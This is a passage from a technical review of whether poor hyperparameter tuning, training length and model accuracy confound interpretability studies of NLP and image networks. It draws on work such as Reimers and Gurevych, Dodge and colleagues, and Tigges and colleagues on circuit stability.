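
| Comparison | Measure | CNN encoder | LSTM encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways study, one network each | Development F1 | 94.4 | 83.7 |
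| 217 shared configurations | Share with the best test F1 | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Shared settings, five seeds | Mean test F1 | 91.11 | 91.08 |

Development scores for the two encoders are also close in networks tuned by their builders. Ma and Hovy reached 94.74 with the CNN. The best-known system with an LSTM encoder comes from a 2016 paper by Lample and colleagues. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, ran that system with 41 seeds, and the best run had a development F1 of 94.44, about 10.7 points above the LSTM network in the pathways study. The best of 41 runs overstates typical performance, but the test scores of those runs all lay between 90.19 and 91.14, so a typical run probably scored nearly as well on the development set.

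The choice of encoder therefore seems to explain very little of the gap. Even a network that ignored the letters completely should have beaten 83.7 on the development data. Yang and colleagues' networks without any encoder had a test F1 of 89.31, and scores are usually about three points higher on the development set than on this test set.

An unlucky seed is also unlikely to explain the gap. Reimers and Gurevych trained 406 NER configurations twice with different seeds, and the largest difference between two runs of the same configuration was 2.59 points. Most individual settings also have too small an effect to explain it. Leaving out dropout lowered scores by a median of 0.79 points. The least suitable word embeddings lowered them by 1.17 points, and using one LSTM layer instead of two lowered them by 0.53.

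The optimiser is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter by the learning rate times the slope of the loss, had a median test F1 5.38 points below the best optimiser's, with a standard deviation of 13 points across configurations. It often failed to converge, and its median run took 42 epochs, against nine for the best optimiser. A network trained with SGD could easily lose ten points if the learning rate was poor or training stopped too early. A programming error could have the same effect, so it is uncertain whether tuning alone would have closed the gap.

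The evidence on SGD is an example of this confound. Yang and colleagues found that SGD was significantly better than every other optimiser they tried, but Reimers and Gurevych, who set its learning rate by hand, had ranked it last on the same NER data. Both studies were careful, and the most likely explanation is that one team's learning rate suited its networks better.

### How much of the entailment gap tuning might close

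The entailment models differ in much more than one component, so a real difference in performance is more plausible. Decomposable attention scores 15.4 points higher on development F1.

Naik and colleagues' simple BiLSTM reached 70.2% accuracy, which is a rough guide to what a BiLSTM encoder can do. If F1 and accuracy were interchangeable, raising the pathways study's BiLSTM from 57.4 to 70.2 would shrink the gap between it and the decomposable attention model from 15.4 points to 2.6. This assumes that the decomposable attention model's score would stay the same. Tuning might improve that model too, but it probably has less room to improve, since even ESIM, a stronger design, reached only 72.3% test accuracy when trained on MultiNLI alone.

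F1 and accuracy are not always interchangeable, however. Fiacco and colleagues don't say how they combined the F1 scores for the three labels. If they pooled all the pairs before calculating precision and recall, F1 equals accuracy, because every error is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another. If they calculated F1 for each label and took the average, the two can differ a lot. For example, on data with equal numbers of each label, a model might get every entailment and contradiction right but split the neutral pairs evenly between those two labels. Its accuracy would be 66.7%, but its F1 scores would be 80%, 80% and 0%, which average 53.3%.

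A BiLSTM encoder with an F1 of 57.4 could have respectable accuracy if it almost never predicted one of the three labels. That would be odd for a well-trained network on MultiNLI, and would itself be a reason to doubt the comparison.

Some evidence from another data set also suggests that tuning narrows the gap between entailment designs. Dodge and colleagues ran 100-trial searches for decomposable attention and three other models, including ESIM, on SciTail, a set of entailment questions drawn from science exams. The best development accuracy was 82.8% for ESIM and 82.7% for decomposable attention. ESIM reads each sentence in order with BiLSTMs, as the BiLSTM encoder does, but it also matches words between the sentences. The near tie shows that reading words in order need not be a handicap, but a BiLSTM encoder without this matching might still do worse.

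Tuning could plausibly close most of the 15.4-point gap, but this is a guess because it combines different measures and relies on a BiLSTM that another team built.

### Which of the study's contrasts are in doubt

A difference between architectures is most doubtful when it depends on the lower-scoring network lacking something, since better tuning might have produced it. Similarities are safer, because if a probe does equally well on a strong network and a weak one, the weak network's settings didn't prevent it from carrying the information.

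| Contrast in the pathways study | In doubt because of tuning? |
|---|---|
| Decomposable attention has 15 pathways, the BiLSTM encoder 175 | Yes |
| Single pathways correlate more strongly with predictions in decomposable attention | Yes |
| The antonym probe scores 0.93 on decomposable attention, 0.38 on the BiLSTM encoder | Partly |
| Probes for length difference score 0.98 on both entailment models | Hardly |
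| Probes for capital letters and title case do equally well on both NER models | Hardly |
| Only the network with the CNN encoder has a pathway for capitals, "van" and "de" | Yes, as a claim about encoders |
| The network with the LSTM encoder has a more organised pathway for title case | Yes |
| Something other than surface features explains why the NER models disagree | Yes, as a claim about encoders |

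The antonym contrast is only partly in doubt, because by design a linear probe can't compare the BiLSTM encoder's two sentence vectors, whatever the settings. Tuning might change the size of the difference without removing it.

In the study in the last row, Fiacco and colleagues looked for pathways that correlate with disagreement between two NER models, one with an F1 of about 84 and the other about 94. The weaker model is probably wrong on most of the words where they disagree, so the analysis may have picked out whatever caused that model's unusual errors. Two models that both scored about 94 would disagree about fewer words, and perhaps about different kinds of word.

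None of these contrasts has been shown to be false, and a rerun with better settings might reproduce all of them. Until someone tries, the only case against them is that lack of tuning, a known alternative explanation, has not been ruled out.

### How the better design can depend on the number of trials

Dodge and colleagues devised a way to show how a comparison depends on tuning. They ask what score a researcher should expect from the best of n random trials, and call the answer expected validation performance. Researchers can calculate it from the scores of a search they have already run:

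E(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of those scores that are at most v. The first term in the brackets is the probability that the best score in n trials is at most v. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose that four trials of design A score 57, 62, 66 and 70, and four trials of design B score 64, 65, 67 and 68. For two trials of A, the chance that the best score is 66 is (3/4)² − (2/4)², or 5/16. The chances for 57, 62 and 70 are 1/16, 3/16 and 7/16, so the expected best score is

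(57 × 1 + 62 × 3 + 66 × 5 + 70 × 7) / 16 = 66.4

| Number of trials | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| 3 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 68.5 | 67.6 |

B is better for a researcher who tries one or two combinations of settings, and A is better for one who tries three or more. The expected score for four trials of A is still below 70 because the formula allows the same combination to come up more than once.

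A study that compares one network of each design in effect draws one score from each list. A wins six of the 16 possible pairs, even though its best settings outperform all of B's. Results could range from an 11-point lead for B to a six-point lead for A. A large gap between two single networks is therefore weak evidence about which design is better, unless the researcher knows that scores for both designs vary little.

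Real searches can behave the same way. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a CNN, which classified sentences from film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and the CNN for larger ones. The team that published the SciTail data set had concluded that its model, DGEM, beat the three other models tested. DGEM needed about 20 trials to reach its published score in expectation, while a simple model based on word overlap needed two. After 100 trials, DGEM and the word-overlap model had the same best development accuracy, 81.2%, behind ESIM and decomposable attention.

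Researchers can adapt the formula to interpretability by replacing the score v outside the brackets with a measure of the winning network's internals. In an invented example, an antonym probe scores 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 on A's four networks, from lowest to highest development score, and 0.70 on all of B's. With one trial, the expected probe score is 0.63 for A and 0.70 for B, so B seems to carry more information about antonyms. With four trials, A's expected score rises to 0.82, and A seems to carry more. In a real study, the probe score might not rise with the development score.

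### Equal tuning budgets

The simplest remedy is to give both designs the same number of tuning trials. Dodge and colleagues point out that when budgets differ, the result is easy to interpret only if the design with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning for it would not change the conclusion. If the other wins, the reason might be the design, the larger budget or both.

Giving each model the same number of trials is not always fair, though, because some models take longer to train. 100 trials of DGEM on SciTail took 28 hours, while 100 trials of the word-overlap model took less than four. Researchers also search different ranges for different designs. They have used some designs for years and know roughly which values work, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much this experience helps.

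Using identical settings for both designs avoids the question of budgets but can put one design at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues wanted to compare 12 designs under the same settings. When they replaced the LSTM that reads the whole sentence with a CNN, the model had trouble converging at the usual learning rate of 0.015, so they lowered the rate to 0.005 and doubled the number of epochs to 200. With identical settings, the CNN would have looked much worse than it is.

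Reimers and Gurevych's approach is more robust because it doesn't depend on one choice of settings. They trained both versions under each of many random configurations and counted how often each version won. Interpretability researchers could do the same with the number of pathways or a probe's score. If one design had more pathways in all of eight configurations, the probability of either design doing so by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%, which is below the 1% threshold that Reimers and Gurevych used. This would require training 16 networks, a modest amount of work for designs that train as quickly as those in the pathways study.

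### Networks matched on score

Researchers can also compare networks that perform equally well. If a BiLSTM encoder and a decomposable attention model both score 70, a difference in their internals can't be due to one doing the task better. For example, Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense transformers at equal loss, and they didn't have to make the dense models worse to do so.

Matching performance is harder when one design can't reach the other's score. The researcher then has to weaken the stronger design, for instance by stopping its training early or shrinking its layers. A decomposable attention model stopped at 57.4 would match the BiLSTM encoder in the pathways study, but it would be only partly trained. Any difference between the two might then come from the early stop, which would replace the performance gap as a confound.

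Matching models by score can also remove the effect the researcher wants to find. Suppose decomposable attention scores higher because it represents word meaning better. A low-scoring version probably represents word meaning badly, so comparing it with a BiLSTM encoder would hide the advantage. A matched comparison can show how two designs reach the same performance, but it can't explain why one usually does better.

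This difficulty hardly arises for the two NER encoders, because decent settings bring both to about 91 on the test data. Encoders with equal overall scores can still differ on particular kinds of names. Yang and colleagues split the test names by whether the network had seen the words before. The LSTM encoder had an F1 of 92.2 on names made up of familiar words and 78.6 on names with words missing from both the training data and the word embeddings. The CNN encoder had 91.8 and 81.6. The difference on unfamiliar words may be chance, since each figure comes from one network and Yang and colleagues regard the encoders as comparable there. But a study of internals could try to explain this sort of difference without a 10-point gap in overall scores complicating the comparison.

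### Several runs of each design

Training each architecture with several random seeds shows how much of a difference between them is due to chance, but poor tuning still confounds the comparison if all the runs share the same bad settings.

When Reimers and Gurevych reran two published NER systems with many random seeds, the ranking of the two reversed. Ma and Hovy had reported a test F1 of 91.21 for their system with the CNN encoder and claimed a significant improvement over Lample and colleagues' 90.94 with the LSTM encoder. In the reruns, Ma and Hovy's system had a median F1 of 90.64 over 86 seeds, while Lample and colleagues' system had a median of 90.81 over 41 seeds. The difference between the two sets of scores was statistically significant.

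These 127 runs correctly showed that one complete system was slightly better than the other, but the difference apparently did not come from the encoder. When Reimers and Gurevych kept everything else the same, the encoders performed equally well. A researcher with only the 127 runs might have concluded that LSTMs are the better encoders.

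## Whether training and tuning change what is inside a model

Researchers who study an untuned network usually hope that tuning would make it better at the task without changing how it works. If they are right, a finding about its internals will probably also hold for a tuned network. Direct tests of this are hard to find, but several teams have changed the training program, the length of training or the regularisation (anything that discourages overfitting, such as dropout) and looked at what else changed.

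### The same networks under two training programs

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) trained entailment models on MultiNLI using both their own program and the standard trainer from Hugging Face, a widely used software library. Both programs used the same type of optimiser and similar learning rates. The team then tested the models on HANS, the test set that exposes word-overlap shortcuts.

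Some were ordinary fine-tuned models, which process the two sentences together. Others used BERT to turn each sentence into a separate vector, then compared the two vectors with a small classifier. These two-encoder models resemble the BiLSTM encoder in the pathways study.

| Model | Standard trainer: MultiNLI | Standard trainer: HANS | Runs | Own trainer: MultiNLI | Own trainer: HANS | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
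| Two-encoder BERT-base | 58.9% | 52.8% | 1 | 76.5% | 51.3% | 3 |
| Two-encoder BERT-large | 59.9% | 51.2% | 1 | 78.7% | 52.5% | 1 |
| BERT-base | 83.7% | 54.0% | 3 | 84.0% | 69% | 16 |
| BERT-large | 85.9% | 72.0% | 3 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 3 |
| ALBERT-large | 85.1% | 70.6% | 3 | 85.5% | 70.5% | 4 |

Changing the trainer raised the two-encoder BERT-base's score on MultiNLI by 17.6 points, more than the gap between the entailment models in the pathways study. The lower score comes from a single run, but the larger two-encoder model gained 18.8 points, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the difference.

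Neither two-encoder model did noticeably better on HANS, but this does not establish that the weak network relied on the same shortcuts as the strong one and could stand in for it in a study of shortcuts. The HANS figures average the pairs where the shortcuts work and the pairs where they fail, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. The weak network may have been closer to guessing and the strong one closer to following the shortcuts, without changing the average. Separate figures for the two kinds of pair would show whether this happened.

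The ordinary BERT models changed in the opposite way. BERT-base gained only 0.3 points on MultiNLI but 15 on HANS. The 16 runs with the team's own trainer had a standard deviation of 4 points, so their average has a standard error of 1, and the gain is too large to be chance. BERT-large gained 5.8 points on HANS, about three times the standard error of the difference, but each side had only three runs. ALBERT-large, a relative of BERT that shares parameters to save space, didn't gain at all.

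Like the 100 BERT models that differed only in their seeds, these models had nearly equal development scores but worked differently on some inputs. Here the difference came from the training set-up, but Bhargava and colleagues did not isolate which part was responsible. They suggest that batch size may explain why runs with their own trainer varied more. They also found that longer fine-tuning improves HANS accuracy while hardly affecting MultiNLI accuracy in the larger models.

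### Training after the development score levels off

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI for 20 epochs and tested it after each one. Accuracy on the development set levelled off at about the third epoch, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

They trace this to a small number of training examples. In 727 of the roughly 393,000 training pairs, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the answer is not "entailment". These pairs contradict the overlap shortcut and make up less than 0.2% of the data. If they are equally rare in the development set, a model that went from getting them all wrong to getting them all right would gain less than 0.2 points, too little for a researcher watching the development score to notice.

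The training loss supports this explanation. On a broader group of such pairs, with at least 80% overlap, it took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than the average loss. Tu and colleagues also removed training pairs that contradict the shortcut, starting with those that had the most overlap. This lowered HANS accuracy much more than removing the same number of pairs at random. Once they had removed enough of the contradicting pairs, most of the pre-trained models did no better than guessing.

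However, the benefit of longer training may depend on pre-training. Tu and colleagues also trained a BERT-base from random weights, and it reached 67.9% on MultiNLI but only 49.9% on HANS. The entailment networks in the pathways study also had no such pre-training, so more epochs might well have raised their F1 without making them less dependent on shortcuts.

Longer training does not always help a pre-trained model either. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned MT-DNN-large, a version of BERT with extra training on nine language tasks. Between the second and third epochs, its MultiNLI accuracy fell only from 86.69% to 86.59%, but its accuracy on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail dropped from 47.4% to 42.5%.

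Scores on some types of sentence changed by more than that average, in both directions. The model improved by 24.3 points on sentences with adverbs such as "hopefully" and "maybe", and by 11.8 on those with verbs such as "believed". It got worse by 24.4 points on passives and by 12.4 on conjunctions. Chien and Kalita report no repeat runs, so the pattern may be specific to this run. Even if it is, a description of how this network handled passives after two epochs would have been out of date after three.

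### Slow changes in small transformers

HANS measures behaviour, so these studies show that something inside the models changed, but not what. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also measured the models' internals. They trained small transformers on artificial language tasks where two rules each fit all the training data.

One task is to turn a statement into a question. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?", and a model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that has barked can swim". Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Has the dog that barked can swim?" The second rule, which depends on the sentence's structure, gives the correct question, "Can the dog that has barked swim?"

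Murty and colleagues trained transformers at five depths, from two to ten layers, with ten random seeds for each. At the best depth, accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off early. If training had stopped at the best development score, as is common in practice, average accuracy on the new kinds of sentence would have been below 40% for questions and below 50% for a similar task with verb tenses. Earlier studies had stopped there and concluded that transformers can't learn the structural rule. With much longer training, average accuracy reached about 80%, and several seeds came close to perfect. Murty and colleagues call this delayed improvement structural grokking.

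Depth also affected which rule a model learned. Models of medium depth learned the structural rule with most seeds, but very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. A model of the wrong depth could therefore do very well on the development set and still follow the simpler rule.

The team measured how closely a network that combines words in a tree, phrase by phrase, could approximate each transformer's computation. This score rose during training at every model depth they analysed, and was highest at the depth that generalised best. The weights also grew larger and attention became more concentrated on a few words, but neither change distinguished that depth from the others.

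The tree measure shows that a model's computation can keep changing after its development score has stopped changing. An ordinary search that chose the number of epochs by development score would probably pick a model from before much of this change. In this case, tuning would select a network that follows the wrong rule. The tree measure can't show whether a particular model has learned the rule, though, because it also rose in models that never did.

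It is less clear how much of this is due to the transformer itself. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) objects that earlier work attributed the preference for structural rules to a model's architecture or training objective, and emphasises the training data instead. In Tu and colleagues' work, too, a tiny part of the data (727 sentence pairs) had a large effect, which is a reason to take this objection seriously.

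### Sudden changes early in training

A model that stopped training early may lack structures that a finished one has. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT from scratch with three seeds and tracked attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss, which came between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in every run. Soon afterwards the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

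The heads might have been a side effect of training with no bearing on grammar. Across seeds, in fact, models with more of this kind of attention were not better at language tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × attention to grammatical neighbours

A positive λ penalises this kind of attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language tasks, and BLiMP tests grammar using pairs of sentences where only one is acceptable.

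| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising this attention throughout training damaged the models' grammar, so they do seem to need it while they learn. The lack of correlation across seeds doesn't contradict this. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may need only a certain amount of this attention for its grammar to improve, in which case more would make little difference.

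The penalised models had a sudden drop in loss at about 6,000 steps, earlier than the normal model, and briefly outperformed it. Chen and colleagues infer that they had adopted a different strategy, one that normally competes with the grammatical heads. During that period, the models with the less typical internals therefore had the better score. If the penalty continued past the drop, the heads never appeared in the usual way, even after the team removed the penalty.

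A penalty on attention is more targeted than a change of learning rate, and nobody would normally apply one by accident. Still, it shows that a setting in the first few thousand steps can have a lasting effect on the structures a network develops.

### Circuits in growing language models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for stability. The researchers looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as the models trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each size of Pythia model has 154 saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. A circuit had to keep at least 80% of the full model's performance on a task when the researchers disrupted everything outside it.

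Tigges and colleagues studied four tasks simple enough for small models and analysed the indirect-object task in the most detail. In the example about Mary and John at the store, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this to direct attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

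The heads that do these jobs changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as days of the week, lost that function towards the end of training as a different head took over. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant.

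Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the sequence of steps had changed along with the heads. For each step they calculated

share = effect of disabling these heads / effect of disabling everything that could influence the next step

If, for example, disabling the S-inhibition heads reduces the model's preference for the right name by 1.2 through the name movers, and disabling every earlier component reduces it by 2, the S-inhibition heads' share is 60%. In the real models, the shares were generally above 50%, and those for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads were above 70%. The shares remained stable once the circuit had formed, in every model size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

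This is encouraging for people who study small or partly trained models. But Tigges and colleagues ran the check on only one task, and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others had, and larger models generally had larger circuits. The circuit for choosing a pronoun of the right gender sometimes changed considerably late in training. All the models come from one family and share a training set-up, so the results cover length of training and model size, but not learning rates or dropout.

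### How the findings fit together

Some studies find stable circuits, while others find grammatical heads that appear suddenly and entailment models that keep changing after their scores have levelled off. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams studied different stages of training. Tigges and colleagues measured the algorithm only after its circuit had formed, and they write that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training. Chen and colleagues studied a period when the relevant structure was still forming.

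It also matters which score has levelled off. Tigges and colleagues tracked performance on the task they were explaining, and found a stable algorithm after that performance had levelled off. In the entailment and question experiments, the development score had levelled off but performance on the unusual sentences had not. The models were still learning the behaviour of interest, so it isn't surprising that their internals were still changing.

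A researcher who needs to know whether a network has finished changing should therefore track the behaviour under study rather than the overall development score. Even this doesn't guarantee an answer, because the tree scores rose in models that never learned the structural rule, and different heads can take over a function without visibly changing the output. A constant score on that behaviour makes a stable algorithm more plausible, but only analysing several checkpoints can confirm it.

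### Dropout, batch normalisation and single units

None of these language studies compared a model's circuits under different learning rates or dropout rates. Experiments on image recognition networks come closer, though they mostly examined single units rather than circuits. Those networks are older and have different architectures, so the results may not apply to language models.

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a way to count the units in an image network that respond to a recognisable concept, such as a dog or a striped texture. The method marks the areas of an image where a unit is most active and compares them with areas that people have labelled. The overlap score is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. If the method marks 300 pixels for a unit, the label "dog" covers 500 and the two areas share 100, the score is 100/700, or about 0.14. Zhou, Bau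 and colleagues (2017) counted any unit scoring above 0.04 as a detector in their longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*.

The researchers trained several versions of AlexNet, an early image network, to recognise scenes.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline settings, three new seeds | 50.0% | Similar numbers with each seed |
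| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | Far fewer interpretable units |

Batch normalisation rescales the activity of each unit during training, and people usually add it to speed up training. Here it gave the best accuracy and the least interpretable units. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer, and making some changes to the layers after it, produced many more detectors but changed accuracy by only about half a point.

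However, a network with fewer recognisable units has not necessarily learned different things. Suppose one unit responds to dogs with strength a and another to grass with strength b. A network could instead have units with strengths (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Neither would be a clean detector, but the next layer could recover a and b exactly. *Network Dissection* applied a random mixture of this kind to all 256 units in one layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the mixed units carried exactly the same information. Batch normalisation may have its effect partly by mixing units in this way, so the effect casts more doubt on claims about single units than on claims about what a whole layer represents.

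Single units can also change their function during training. Zhou and colleagues found two units that detected roads before they became detectors of cars and aeroplanes. When they retrained an object-trained network on scenes, 139 of 256 units kept the same concept, and 135 did when they retrained a scene-trained network on objects. Retraining on a new task is a much larger change than tuning, so tuning would probably change the concepts of fewer units.

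### Settings that change both the score and the internals

Accuracy hardly changed in the experiments with AlexNet, but *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) examined networks whose performance differed. The team trained 200 networks with the same design on the same small photographs, changing only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The learning rate caused some of the difference in performance, so this is close to a comparison of tuned and untuned models.

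They then switched off units one by one in random order and recorded how fast accuracy fell. The five networks that did worst on new images lost accuracy faster than the five that did best. Among all 200 networks, dependence on single units seemed to shift abruptly from one level to another, although Morcos and colleagues caution that the way training finds solutions may have caused this.

In another experiment, they trained two networks for each of 96 hyperparameter settings. Networks that kept more of their accuracy when units were removed also tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.914. A researcher studying a badly tuned network might therefore conclude that it relies mostly on a few units, when a better-tuned network of the same design would rely on more of them. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that poor settings can systematically change a network's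 internals, at least in image networks.

It also shows why a unit's apparent meaning is a poor guide to its importance. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

A unit whose activity averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. In these photograph networks, removing highly selective units tended to do less damage than removing others (rank correlation −0.428). Batch normalisation reduced both selectivity and dependence on single units.

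The evidence on dropout is more mixed. Morcos and colleagues found that dropout protects a network against losing units only up to roughly the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that fraction, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy quickly. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that dropout reduced the class information in single units, whereas the AlexNet without dropout in *Network Dissection* had fewer object detectors than the baseline. The last two results may be compatible, because one experiment added dropout to the layer under study, the other removed it from later layers, and they measured different things. It is too early to say whether dropout generally makes units more or less interpretable.

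Counts of units also can't show whether two networks have learned the same concepts. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) offer a better tool in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their method takes the images that most strongly activate a unit and uses a separate model, trained to relate images to text, to turn them into a vector representing the unit's concept. To compare two networks, it finds the closest match in network B for each unit in network A and averages the similarities.

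The result depends on which network comes first, and this would be useful for testing stand-ins. Suppose a weak network has two units, each with a best match of 0.9 in a tuned network, while the tuned network has four units, with best matches of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in the weak one. The similarity is 0.9 from weak to tuned and 0.6 from tuned to weak. The weak network would then have learned part of what the tuned one had, and little else. If both figures were low, the two networks would have learned different things. Even two high figures would not prove that the networks use their concepts in the same way.

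### What carries over from a weak model

A weak model is most likely to be a good stand-in when the finding is about how it does something simple and already does it reliably. The Pythia results support this for one such algorithm, but they don't suggest that the same heads or the same number of components will be involved. In the pathways study, the better NER network scored 94.4, so a finding that it uses capital letters to recognise names would probably still hold after tuning, though the particular group of neurons that responds to capitals, "van" and "de" might not remain.

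Findings about failures are much less likely to carry over to tuned models. Longer training raised HANS accuracy in one model and lowered it in another, while MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed. If a weak entailment model relies on word overlap, its tuned version may rely on it more, less or equally. The absence of a structure is even weaker evidence for a general claim, because some structures appear suddenly during training, and training may have ended before they appeared.

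Claims about how a network's computation is spread across its units are also doubtful, because in image networks the spread changes with learning rate, batch normalisation and layer width. One such claim is that the two entailment models have different numbers of pathways, 15 and 175.

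## Whether interpretation methods work less well on weak models

An interpretation method might describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one. Researchers who study an untuned network would then get a true account of it, even if the account didn't apply to a tuned one. But if methods become less reliable as models get worse, their claims about the untuned network itself are also in doubt.

To test this directly, researchers would have to compare a method's output with what the model has learned, which they seldom know. Most experiments therefore measure something easier, such as how much the output varies between training runs, or whether the method finds evidence planted in the data. A method can score badly on these measures even if it describes a weak model perfectly.

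### Feature rankings from models with less data

In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) deliberately made models less accurate by training them on smaller and smaller shares of the available data. They used 25 data sets for yes-or-no predictions, in fields ranging from healthcare to manufacturing, and kept 30% of each for testing. At each training size they drew 200 random samples, trained four types of model on each, including logistic regression and XGBoost, and ranked the features by importance with SHAP and other methods.

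One of Liu and Udell's measures is how often the most common ordering of the top three features occurs. If that ordering appears in 90 of the 200 rankings, the score is 0.45. The other measure is based on how many swaps of neighbouring features it takes to turn one ranking into another. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C are one swap apart out of a possible three, so the distance between them is 1/3. Liu and Udell gave more weight to swaps near the top, used only the top ten features, and reversed the scale so that 1 means complete agreement.

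They then grouped the models by F1 as low (0.5 to 0.65), medium (0.65 to 0.8) or high (above 0.8). Both measures rose with accuracy, for rankings of the features that matter to the whole model and for rankings that explain single predictions. For whole models, SHAP applied to XGBoost gave the steadiest rankings at low accuracy, while comparing the coefficients of a logistic regression did best at high accuracy.

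Neither measure shows whether a ranking is correct. Liu and Udell treat the first measure as an upper limit on the chance of a correct ranking, because the correct ranking can't occur more often than the most common one. In the example, the correct ranking might occur in as many as 90 of the 200 runs or in none.

The limit also depends on one ranking being correct for all 200 models. Models trained on different samples may rely on different features, in which case a perfect method would produce different rankings. Small samples differ from one another more than large ones do, so the models trained on them probably differed more too. The differences in rankings may therefore reflect variation among the models rather than errors in the methods. This variation would still be a good reason not to trust a single ranking from an inaccurate model for claims about the data.

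Liu and Udell reduced the data but did not test poor settings, which could have a different effect. For example, a decision tree limited to a single split could, like a lasso that fits poorly, be inaccurate and still choose the same feature from almost every sample.

### Image networks with random settings

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) bears more directly on tuning. It uses a public collection of small image networks, with 30,000 for each of four data sets. All have the same design, with three convolutional layers and 4,970 parameters. The collection's creators chose the hyperparameters at random, including the optimiser, learning rate, dropout rate and scale of the starting weights, so many of the networks are badly configured.

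| Data set | Accuracy, worst 20% | Accuracy, middle 20% | Accuracy, best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 5–15% | 25–33% | 50–57% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 7–17% | 19.5–19.6% | 65–78% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4–11% | 35–73% | 97–98% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 1–11% | 47–68% | 85–88% |

Each data set has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The very narrow middle range for house numbers suggests that many of those networks gave the same answer to every picture. Even the best CIFAR-10 networks are weak, because a network this small can't do much better.

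Karimi and colleagues borrowed the idea of a treatment effect from medicine. A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between how the patient does with it and without it. Here each image is a patient and each hyperparameter is a treatment. When two networks that differ only in their optimiser are given the same image, the optimiser's effect on the prediction is the distance between the two sets of class probabilities, and its effect on the explanation is the distance between the two heat maps. If one network gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two classes and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, the squared distance between the predictions is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. They tried four measures of distance, and the choice made little difference.

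If heat maps explain predictions, a setting that greatly changes the prediction should also greatly change the heat map, so the two effects should be correlated. For reference, Karimi and colleagues included a useless "explanation" that repeats the prediction, for which the correlation is 1. They compared it with four real methods. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer.

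For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was higher in more accurate networks, though it dropped again in the best 1%. It never exceeded about 0.5 for any real method. On this measure, these two of the four methods seem to work less well on weak networks. However, Karimi and colleagues note that the relationship looked similar in networks with about 33% accuracy and in the top networks, so the improvement wasn't steady.

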